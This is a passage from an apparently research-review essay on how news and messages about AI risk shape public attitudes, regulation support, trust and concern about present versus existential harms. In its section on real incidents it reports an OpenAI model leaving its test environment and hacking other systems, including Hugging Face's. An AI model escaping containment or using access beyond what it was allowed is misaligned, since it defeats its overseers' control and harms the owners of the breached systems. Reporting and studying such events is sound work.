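The negative text had some effect on attitudes beyond its own subject. Readers became more pessimistic about AI's impact on humanity, by 10.5 points, and expected to use chatbots less over the next six months. They also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives and work, but those smaller changes disappeared without statistical controls. The positive text did not improve people's view of AI's impact on humanity. This is weak evidence that bad news has wider effects than good news, because the texts also differed in subject. The positive text was about energy use and carbon emissions in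 buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general and named ChatGPT, so it was more likely to affect people's general opinion.

The evidence on regulation is weaker than the headline result suggests. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted that the negative text would increase support, so they used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. It gave a p-value of 0.027. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.054, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect is also small, at about 0.1 standard deviations. The mock risk article had a similar effect (0.12) in a separate experiment, and the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

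### Why concern does not turn neatly into policy support

Part of the explanation may be that many people already want regulation. In Brodeur and colleagues' control group, average support for stricter rules was 42 on the scale from −100 to 100. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found strong agreement that AI requires regulation in all seven countries surveyed in December 2025, with the highest levels in China, the UK and the US. A warning cannot convert people who already favour regulation. But average support of 42 could still rise a lot, so this cannot be the full explanation.

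People can also worry about AI while wanting more of it. In the control group of the mock-article experiment, Palm and colleagues found that average concern about eight possible developments, from election fakes to robot carers, was 4.45 out of 7. Each additional point of agreement that scientists should understand all the future problems before releasing more AI was associated with 0.22 points more concern, but only 0.07 points less support for developing AI. Someone who hopes for better cancer treatment may want the research to continue and still be nervous about how it will turn out.

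To support regulation, a worried person must also think that a new law would help. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reanalysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, using a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict which others. Whether people wanted legal requirements for AI depended strongly on whether they considered the EU's planned rules appropriate, too strict or too weak, and also on their politics. People who took an interest in AI and looked for information about it were more likely to have heard of the rules, but having heard of them does not mean supporting them. Cremaschi and colleagues decided in advance which kinds of variables could influence which, so the arrows on their map do not prove that one opinion caused another.

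The strongest apparent link between concern and support for regulation comes from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. It measured perceived risk by averaging responses to four statements, one on whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and three on whether it may harm the respondent, people in the US and future generations. It then used perceived risk to predict support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems, controlling for demographics, exposure to AI and three kinds of trust.

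A person one standard deviation higher in perceived risk was 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for a slowdown and 0.59 higher in support for bans. In survey research those are large associations. Taken as cause and effect, they would mean that an article that raised perceived risk by half a standard deviation would raise support for a slowdown by:

$$0.5 \times 0.49 \approx 0.25$$

The two experiments found effects of about 0.1 on support for regulation. They measured different beliefs and policies, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some reason to doubt that the whole association is causal.

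Such a correlation could arise in several other ways. A person who dislikes technology companies may support a ban first and then agree that AI is dangerous because that belief fits with supporting a ban. A general distrust of new technology could produce both answers. Some people also agree more readily than others with any statement, and most of the questions about risk and policy asked for agreement. Adjusting for age, income or politics rules out none of these possibilities. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causal relationships with their data and call for experiments that could.

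Even if worry about AI increases support for regulation, a newspaper article that makes readers more worried may not make them more supportive. Years of experience with unreliable software might make someone both more worried and keener on regulation, while five minutes of reading might change only the worry. Randomly assigning articles in an experiment does not isolate the effect of worry, because readers of a risk article also learn facts, form a view of who is to blame and perhaps get angry, and any of these could affect what they think of a law.

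Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people pairs of invented regulations that varied at random in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Because the researchers randomly assigned the aim, that difference is an effect of the aim. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, but the researchers did not randomly assign those perceptions, so this finding is a correlation, like Bullock and colleagues'.

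One of their comparisons is partly about managers. People with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety than other people, and a stronger preference for government control over control by technology firms. The analysis was exploratory, and the group mixes managers with other professionals. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings about the public also apply to managers.

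### Messages about what scientists agree on

Some researchers try to change opinion by telling people how many experts agree, without setting out the arguments. The idea, called the gateway belief model, comes from work on climate change. In this model, a message about scientific agreement first raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree. That estimate then changes their own beliefs and feelings, which affect the policies they support.

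*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applied the model to AI in two preregistered experiments. The messages led people to perceive more agreement among scientists. This perception was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn linked to more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it. The indirect link through beliefs was stronger when people thought scientists work together poorly, and the one through hope was stronger when they thought scientists work together well.

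These are indirect effects, which researchers calculate by multiplying the estimates for each step. Suppose a message raises people's estimate of scientific agreement by 10 percentage points, and each extra percentage point is associated with 0.02 points more support for research on a 7-point scale. The indirect effect is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 points. The first number is a causal effect because researchers randomly assigned who saw the message, but the second is a correlation between two answers, with the same weaknesses as the link between perceived risk and support for bans. An indirect effect can also be statistically significant even when people who saw the message don't support research more, on average, than people who didn't.

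A climate experiment shows how quickly an effect can shrink along such a chain. Among 10,527 people in 27 countries, a message that scientists agree humans cause climate change reduced misperceptions of that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised climate beliefs by 0.06 to 0.10 and worry by about 0.05, too little to rule out chance. It had no direct effect on support for public action.

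The AI messages were also favourable to AI, so they provide little evidence about the effects of warnings. A comparable warning would need a claim about AI's dangers that scientists agree on. That might be possible for well-documented failures, such as systems that invent facts, but it is much harder for predictions of catastrophe, on which experts differ widely. An honest message about such predictions would have to mention the disagreement, and might make readers think experts agree less than they had assumed.

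### Trust in what?

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that even trust in AI varies between systems, people and situations. A person may rely on a chatbot for recipes but refuse to use it for their tax return.

There is some evidence that framing affects trust in AI. In a German experiment with 862 people, those who read a news-style article about AI's progress trusted AI more than those who read one about its risks, though the first article may have raised trust or the second may have lowered it. Wording that made the AI sound like a machine also raised trust. The same researchers had another 868 people talk to a chatbot that presented either AI's progress or its risks. In that experiment, the framing affected trust only indirectly, because the progress version reduced fear.

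None of these experiments tested whether a risk article lowers trust in AI companies, even though much coverage concerns what those companies have done. Surveys measure only current levels of trust. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents to Bullock and colleagues' survey rated their trust in companies at 3.42 on average, in governments at 3.09 and in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, at 3.99. In the main analysis, people who trusted companies more were less supportive of slowing AI development. Once the researchers accounted for perceived risk, trust in companies no longer predicted opposition to bans.

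Trust in government is the hardest to interpret. In the study by Bullock and colleagues, people who gave governments a higher trust score were *less* supportive of a slowdown, with a correlation of −0.28. People who trust the government tend to trust companies and AI too, so most of them see less need to restrain the industry. Only when the researchers compare people who have the same trust in companies and in AI are those who trust government more also more supportive of regulating AI, probably because they expect the rules to work.

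The main measure also covered more than trust, since two of its three questions were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. With only the trust question, the coefficient for a slowdown fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Lundgren and Tallberg found no association between trust in government and agreement that AI requires regulation, and none for trust in technology firms. They asked about regulation in general, while Bullock and colleagues asked about slowdowns and bans, which demand more of a government. Perceived risk predicted support in both surveys, but the role of trust in government remains unsettled.

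But news about AI can affect trust in government. In a British experiment on taxes, welfare benefits and bail, people trusted the government more when the researchers stressed efficiency gains from its use of AI. The Belgian reassurances about legal and ethical safeguards had no such effect. Perhaps people respond more to better services than to promises of protection, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

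The mock risk article also lowered what the researchers called trust in science by 0.22 points on the 7-point scale, while the benefits article made no detectable difference. The risk article increased agreement, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications. If these effects are real, an article about one technology can slightly change people's view of science as a whole.

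The researchers' measure of "trust", though, is closer to a measure of optimism about technology than of confidence in scientists. They asked whether science enables people to overcome almost any problem or creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones. A reader could move towards the second answer and still believe what scientists say, including those who warn about AI.

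*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that the public viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, chiefly because people thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. The mock article increased the same worry. Political ideology and media habits predicted views of AI science much less well than they predicted views of climate science.

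## Do warnings of extinction draw concern away from present harms?

Headlines about human extinction make people think AI is more capable of causing it. In the main experiments on the question, these headlines did not consistently reduce people's concern about the harm AI does through bias, misinformation or job losses. That is evidence against one form of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern away from immediate harms. But many people who make this claim have newspapers, regulators and funders in mind, and there is much less evidence about those.

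### What the critics claim

The claim that warnings of extinction draw concern away from present harms became common in mid-2023. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's description of the warnings as a magician's sleight of hand. The editorial's writers thought that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine benefited technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

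Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They argue that company laboratories publish poor research that points regulators towards imaginary dangers, and that "AI doomers" then cite it. They want policymakers to rely on solid studies of how automated systems hurt people.

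These complaints combine three claims that need different evidence. The first is that people who read about extinction become less concerned about harms such as biased hiring software. The second is that extinction takes news coverage and committee hearings away from present harms. The third is that funders and regulators put their resources into hypothetical catastrophes and neglect existing victims. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a legislature could spend a month on rogue AI without voters becoming less concerned about present harms.

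Few critics explain how warnings of extinction would distract people from present harms. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, collected examples of the claim from the summer and autumn of 2023 and found only one group of writers who gave a causal explanation. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it. Grunewald points out that the warnings could instead draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or that interest in one danger of AI could increase interest in the others.

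Not all critics dismiss long-term risks. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the non-profit AlgorithmWatch takes them seriously but objects to how much attention superintelligence gets while today's most capable models already need governing.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about individuals in three preregistered experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. In each experiment, one group saw five headlines with opening lines about existential threats, a second saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be similar across groups.

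In February, participants rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, using the question that turned out to mix likelihood with impact. In May, they rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The June experiment included all three ratings. Separate ratings are important for this hypothesis because a reader who has just been thinking about extinction might consider job losses as likely as before but less serious by comparison, and a question about likelihood alone would not detect that.

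The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings. The p-values in brackets take account of the number of hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
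| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven estimates show a rise in ratings of immediate harms, although only the February rise is statistically significant after the adjustment. If the headlines had distracted people from these harms, the ratings should have fallen. A warning about one danger of AI may instead make people slightly more willing to believe in others.

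The exception is the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in May, which was clearly significant before the adjustment but just missed the threshold afterwards. Together with the rise in perceived likelihood, it would suggest that readers thought job losses more likely than before but less serious next to the end of humanity, which is a mild form of distraction. But there was no such fall in the larger June experiment.

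The two experiments differed in more than size. The May participants, half of whom were British, each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while the June participants rated all of them. I would not attribute the difference in results to nationality or format without another experiment, because chance could account for much of it. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a 10-point scale, too small to distinguish from zero.

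Regardless of what they had read, people in June thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This fits a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which CFG's *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports ranked existential risk lowest among the themes. Oddly, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms. Some may have struggled to imagine the effects of something they didn't expect to happen, so the impact ratings probably reflect more than how bad people think each outcome would be.

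### How much does the result rule out?

Failing to find distraction is different from showing that there is none. To show that an effect is absent, researchers decide how small it would have to be for nobody to care about it, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Hoes and Gilardi's main article does not report a test of this kind, but its figures allow a rough one. In June the change in perceived impact was +0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.146. The 95% confidence interval is then:

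$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times 0.146 \approx -0.18 \text{ to } +0.40$$

The same calculation for capability and likelihood, on the same 10-point scale, gives intervals with lower ends of about −0.11 and −0.18. The June data therefore fit poorly with an average fall of more than a fifth of a point. If a change of that size is trivial, this is decent evidence that a few headlines do not distract people from present harms, though the May result warrants some caution.

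The studies tested only a few headlines, however. Participants saw them once and answered straight away, whereas critics are worried about months of coverage. A full article gives readers reasons as well as an alarming claim, and might affect them more in either direction. The participants came from Prolific, an online panel. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but people who regularly take surveys may follow technology more closely than others. The studies also cannot show how managers or officials set priorities at work.

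The control group also saw no headlines, whereas in a newspaper an extinction story may replace a story about biased policing software. If the policing story would have made readers more concerned about bias, replacing it leaves them less concerned than they would have been, even if the extinction story itself does not reduce their concern. Testing this requires directly comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms, and the article's text does not report that comparison.

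People can give every problem a high score on a rating scale, so distraction is easier to detect when they have to choose. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank outcomes, to say how important other issues in society were, and to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development. In May they also measured support for AI policies. These are among the 19 outcomes they list, but the main article gives no results for them. The data are public, so other researchers can check. The petition would still be an imperfect test, since someone might sign it out of fear of extinction. A better test would have people divide $100 between charities that work on different AI problems.

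Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. That describes the findings better than the unqualified claim in the study's title that existential risk narratives "do not distract". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the experiments as disproving the distraction claim in general.

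### Could institutions be distracted even if individuals are not?

Critics can accept Hoes and Gilardi's results and still argue that warnings of extinction draw institutions' attention away from present harms. A person can worry about many risks at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time to examine them.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, who cast doubt on the evidence of present harm. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead emphasise future harm, so that present harm looks small and only they seem able to control the technology. The main example is a September 2023 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, in which she repeated the extinction warning and moments later praised voluntary rules for AI companies. She afterwards pushed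 to weaken the EU's AI Act. These events fit the theory, but ordinary lobbying about the costs of regulation would explain them equally well. Kayser-Bril offers no document or testimony that connects the speech to the later change of policy.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms into premises to check them one at a time. In their version, extinction talk increases hype and investment, helps executives who favour self-regulation to dominate policy debates, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. A further premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether extinction talk had caused it, and whether it would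 take anything away from work on present harms.

They found most of the causal claims weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. In many industries, executives are prominent in policy debates and usually play risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that the bill overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised systems, so concern about other risks helped to defeat it.

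Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data may do little to prevent an existential catastrophe. Their examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The institute has an interest in the answer, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

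Some executives make the distraction argument themselves, which also complicates the idea that extinction talk serves the industry. Grunewald's collection includes a November 2023 warning from Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate challenges. Companies may prefer to focus on whichever risks would cost them least to have regulated, and these differ from firm to firm.

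Calling a shift of attention a "distraction" also assumes that the new subject deserves less attention than the old one. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it, and that *Nature*'s editors overlooked this. If Price is right, shifting some attention towards extinction could be a correction. The principle justifies taking an unlikely catastrophe seriously, but it does not determine how much of a limited budget the catastrophe should get. Grunewald suspects that people will not agree on whether extinction warnings are a distraction until they agree on the size of the risks.

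### Agendas and budgets

Extinction does not seem to have dominated news coverage of AI's harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, classified the risks in 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 33% covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, and 7% covered existential risks. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o did the classification and put about 15% of a checked sample in a clearly wrong category. They are also averages over almost three years, so extinction could have dominated for a few weeks in 2023.

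The clearest case of extinction risk taking up space on a political agenda is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to Grunewald, three of its four roundtables about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That is a reasonable way to divide the work if national governments do address those harms.

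US states did not follow the summit's priorities. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined reports from 18 state committees on AI, all but one from 2023 or later. Discrimination came up in 61% of the reports. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, although 48% of the research documents used for comparison did. Only three of the state reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. States may regard catastrophic risks as a federal matter, so these reports can't show what happened in national policy.

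The committees did favour AI's benefits. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed the benefits and risks for each sector. For government services, the 18 reports together scored 30 out of 36 on benefits and 21 on risks. For agriculture, they mentioned no risks. Federal policy changed for similar reasons. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 had covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, but Migineishvili and colleagues report that the Trump administration began to dismantle such policies, which it saw as barriers to innovation. At least in these cases, economic ambition seems to draw more concern away from present harms than warnings of extinction do.

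Grunewald also looked for changes in public interest and funding. In Google searches, more interest in existential risk was associated with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and with less interest in copyright. Most of the other relationships were too weak to distinguish from zero. The statistical model assumed that nothing except general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is false.

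Grants provide more concrete evidence. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million for five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million for three, almost four times as much per year. Its support for Hanna's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. Funding clearly did not collapse after the extinction warnings, but it might have grown faster without them. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so Grunewald's figures, which stop in late 2023, may miss later effects. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about existential risk, describes each piece of this evidence as weak.

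A related dispute shows why funding is hard to interpret as evidence that one concern has displaced another. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares work on the moral status of robots with work on algorithmic bias. The two fields produced similar numbers of publications but differed substantially in funding and policy influence. The researchers accept that these differences do not prove that one field displaced the other.

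Present harms can also go unstudied for reasons unrelated to extinction. *Brainrot* (2026), which presents addiction and the loss of skills as overlooked risks of AI, suggests that companies prioritize harms that existing law covers, such as discrimination and hate speech. Harmful text and images are also easier to detect than a user's slow loss of ability. The researchers say this explanation rests heavily on their own perception, but it is one of the few attempts to explain how firms choose between AI risks. Nobody has yet run Hoes and Gilardi's experiment on the managers who make those choices.

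## Do vivid scenarios and real incidents persuade more than abstract warnings?

Vivid stories often make a risk feel closer, but they do not reliably make people want to do more about it. Focus groups suggest that a real incident can persuade people who dismiss predictions about AI, though no controlled experiment has confirmed this. Most controlled experiments on vivid stories are about other risks, such as climate change, and none of the research examines managers separately.

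### What makes a scenario persuasive

"AI could cause chaos in hospitals" is an abstract warning. An invented scenario about a night nurse who watches the drug pumps stop one after another is more vivid because it has a character, details and a sequence of events. A writer could make it more plausible by explaining how someone might use AI to break into the pumps, or bring it closer to readers by setting it in their own town. A report that this had happened at a real hospital would add evidence.

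The explanation and the real case give readers a reason to think the danger is more likely. The nurse gives them no such reason, though she may keep them reading until they reach the explanation.

Researchers often group several qualities together as vividness. One widely used definition describes vivid information as emotionally interesting, concrete and easy to picture, and close to the reader in time, space or sensory experience. An experiment based on that definition can't show whether the detail or the closeness caused any effect.

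Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments in which 7,575 people saw either a vivid or a plain version of a message. The vivid versions changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than the plain ones, and intentions by 0.39. These effects are respectable, but results varied a lot, and in some experiments the vivid message did worse. An earlier review had called the effect "weak if existent at all". In another pair of experiments, people rated the vivid message as more persuasive even though it did not change their attitudes more, a problem that also affects message tests.

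The averages are probably too high because Blondé and Girandola left out studies that reported a non-significant result without the underlying figures. They also compared only the lowest and highest levels of vividness when an experiment had several.

### Why detail can make an event seem likelier

Each added detail makes a story less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. For two events $A$ and $B$:

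$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \leq P(A)$$

A reader who finds every step of a scenario likely may conclude that the whole scenario is likely, even when it is not. Suppose a company builds an AI system that can do its own research, the system pursues aims its developers did not intend, the developers fail to notice, and the system gains control of a power grid. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. A fifth step with the same chance lowers it to about 17%.

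Even professional forecasters can judge a detailed scenario likelier than a simpler event it includes. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman ran in 1982. They asked some forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. The average estimate was 0.14%. Other forecasters estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations, and averaged 0.47%. The second event cannot be likelier than the first, but the invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to believe. Yudkowsky advises readers to notice how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

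The forecasters who read the longer version were not necessarily further from the truth, because those who saw only the outcome may not have thought of Poland and so may have set their estimates too low. A detailed scenario about AI can likewise remind people of a danger they had overlooked, but it can also make one particular sequence of events seem too likely. Sceptics, for their part, cannot conclude that the overall risk is low because one story is implausible. If there were ten separate routes to a catastrophe, each with a 2% chance and no overlap between them, the total risk would be 20%.

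*AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, is probably the best-known vivid scenario of AI risk. It describes in detail how AI development could run out of control within a few years. No published experiment appears to have measured how it affects readers' views.

*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on LessWrong, reports a test of a much shorter scenario. In it, 42 people from a Telegram channel estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China. About half of them first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. With about 21 people in each group, a true effect would have to be almost 0.9 standard deviations for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the increase suggested in the title is tentative.

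### Arguments, videos and a public talk

Short abstract arguments seem to change few people's minds about the risk of extinction from AI. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll from 2024. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or take away most of humanity's power, read one of eleven short arguments, then estimated it again. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

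One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people found it about as compelling as the real ones. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised risk estimates most, and those about hostile or superior new agents ranked lower. An appeal to expert opinion ranked last, perhaps because participants distrusted experts. A commenter suggested instead that the appeal may have pulled estimates down, because it gave 5% as an example of the risk experts see and the median participant had started at 11%.

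Counterarguments made a large difference. In a small first round, objections appeared below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them.

Longer articles and videos appeared to have a larger effect in early tests by the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to make the public more aware of existential risks. Soon after ChatGPT launched, the Observatory showed news items and videos about AI and extinction to 500 American and Dutch people, in ten groups of 50. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles.

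Existential Risk Observatory also asked people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction, before and after they watched a video about AI and extinction (*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*). On average, 40% of participants moved AI up their list or added it. But there was no control group, and people who have just watched such a video are likely to mention AI when asked about extinction, so the answers partly measure whether they had been paying attention.

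The most detailed recent study of this kind is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that systems trained on human writing might be better at understanding human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

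About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change. The rise was largest among people who said they had previously heard a little about the subject, at 12 points on average, compared with 10 for those with moderate knowledge and 3 for those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

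The researchers had people choose one of seven ranges, then averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. Near the middle of the scale, moving up one range adds 20 points, so the average rise of 6.4 points is roughly what would happen if a third of the audience moved up one range and everyone else gave the same answer as before.

The study had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from sitting for an hour in a room where most people are worried. Kestin and Soares asked only at the end how much people had known beforehand, and anyone surprised by the talk might have decided that they hadn't known much. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, and Kestin was the moderator. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to please a speaker but do not remove it.

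The audience was also very unusual. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the risk at 5%. The Harvard question required people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. Because these people chose to attend, their reactions can't show how a sceptical audience would respond.

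The AI Impacts poll can serve as a crude substitute for the missing control group. After a short argument, fairly similar numbers of people moved up and down. At the Harvard event, nearly five times as many moved up as down, which random changes of mind are unlikely to explain. The event probably made some newcomers more worried, at least that evening. But it is weak evidence about the effect of vividness, because it combined a speaker, a set of arguments, objections and a long discussion.

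### When the warning becomes news

Prominent people have warned the public about AI many times since ChatGPT's launch, but Trippenbach and colleagues found little strong evidence that the warnings had worked. Dial tests by Engagious suggest one possible reason. In the first round, in late July 2026, participants heard a script saying they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

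Between the July and August rounds, more details came out about an incident in which an OpenAI model left its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that future dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed believable to both conservatives and liberals.

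Real incidents plausibly persuade more than abstract warnings, because trust in the speaker's motives matters less for a description of something a model has already done than for an executive's warning.

But the two rounds can't show that the incident caused the change. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade. It also changed other parts of the script, acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which participants received better. Any of these changes could have made participants more receptive by the time they heard about catastrophes. The published summary contains no participant numbers or dial scores, so readers can't judge how large or consistent the difference was.

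Even a randomised comparison of the two scripts would not separate the effect of evidence from the effect of storytelling, because the account of the incident was both. Researchers could separate them by giving three groups different texts. One group would read a detailed account of the incident, presented as a real event. Another would read the same account presented as something experts think could happen, and be told afterwards that it had happened. The third would read a dry, one-sentence report of the real event. Comparing the first two groups would show how much it matters that the event was real, and comparing the first and third would show how much the storytelling adds.

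It is also unclear whether the incident affected support for policy. In the July round, participants backed all six proposed policies, such as mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as a general idea in both rounds but were more open to specific measures.

Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* links a recent rise in awareness to faster progress in AI and to the heavily reported incidents of summer 2026, but this is a personal impression that the survey did not test.

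### Does a risk that feels close change what people support?

Giving an earlier date for AI risks, the simplest way to make them seem nearer, didn't work well in an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. Many campaigners assume that people ignore these risks because they seem far away. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang told American adults that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no date. The experiment had 2,440 participants.

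According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because the earlier dates, though more urgent, were less believable. None of the dates meaningfully changed support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income.

Stories about a reader's own life may be more persuasive. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (*The As-If Machine*, 2026) built a system that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story in which a risk affects them personally. The participant types, and a language model suggests how each passage might continue. The researchers tested it in two preregistered, randomised experiments, one on science funding (1,007 people) and one on cyberattacks against satellites (894 people).

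In the first experiment, participants spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. In each experiment, one comparison group read a story on the same subject written by experts, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

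| Subject of personal story | Compared with | How close the risk felt | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Experts' story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.10 (not significant) |
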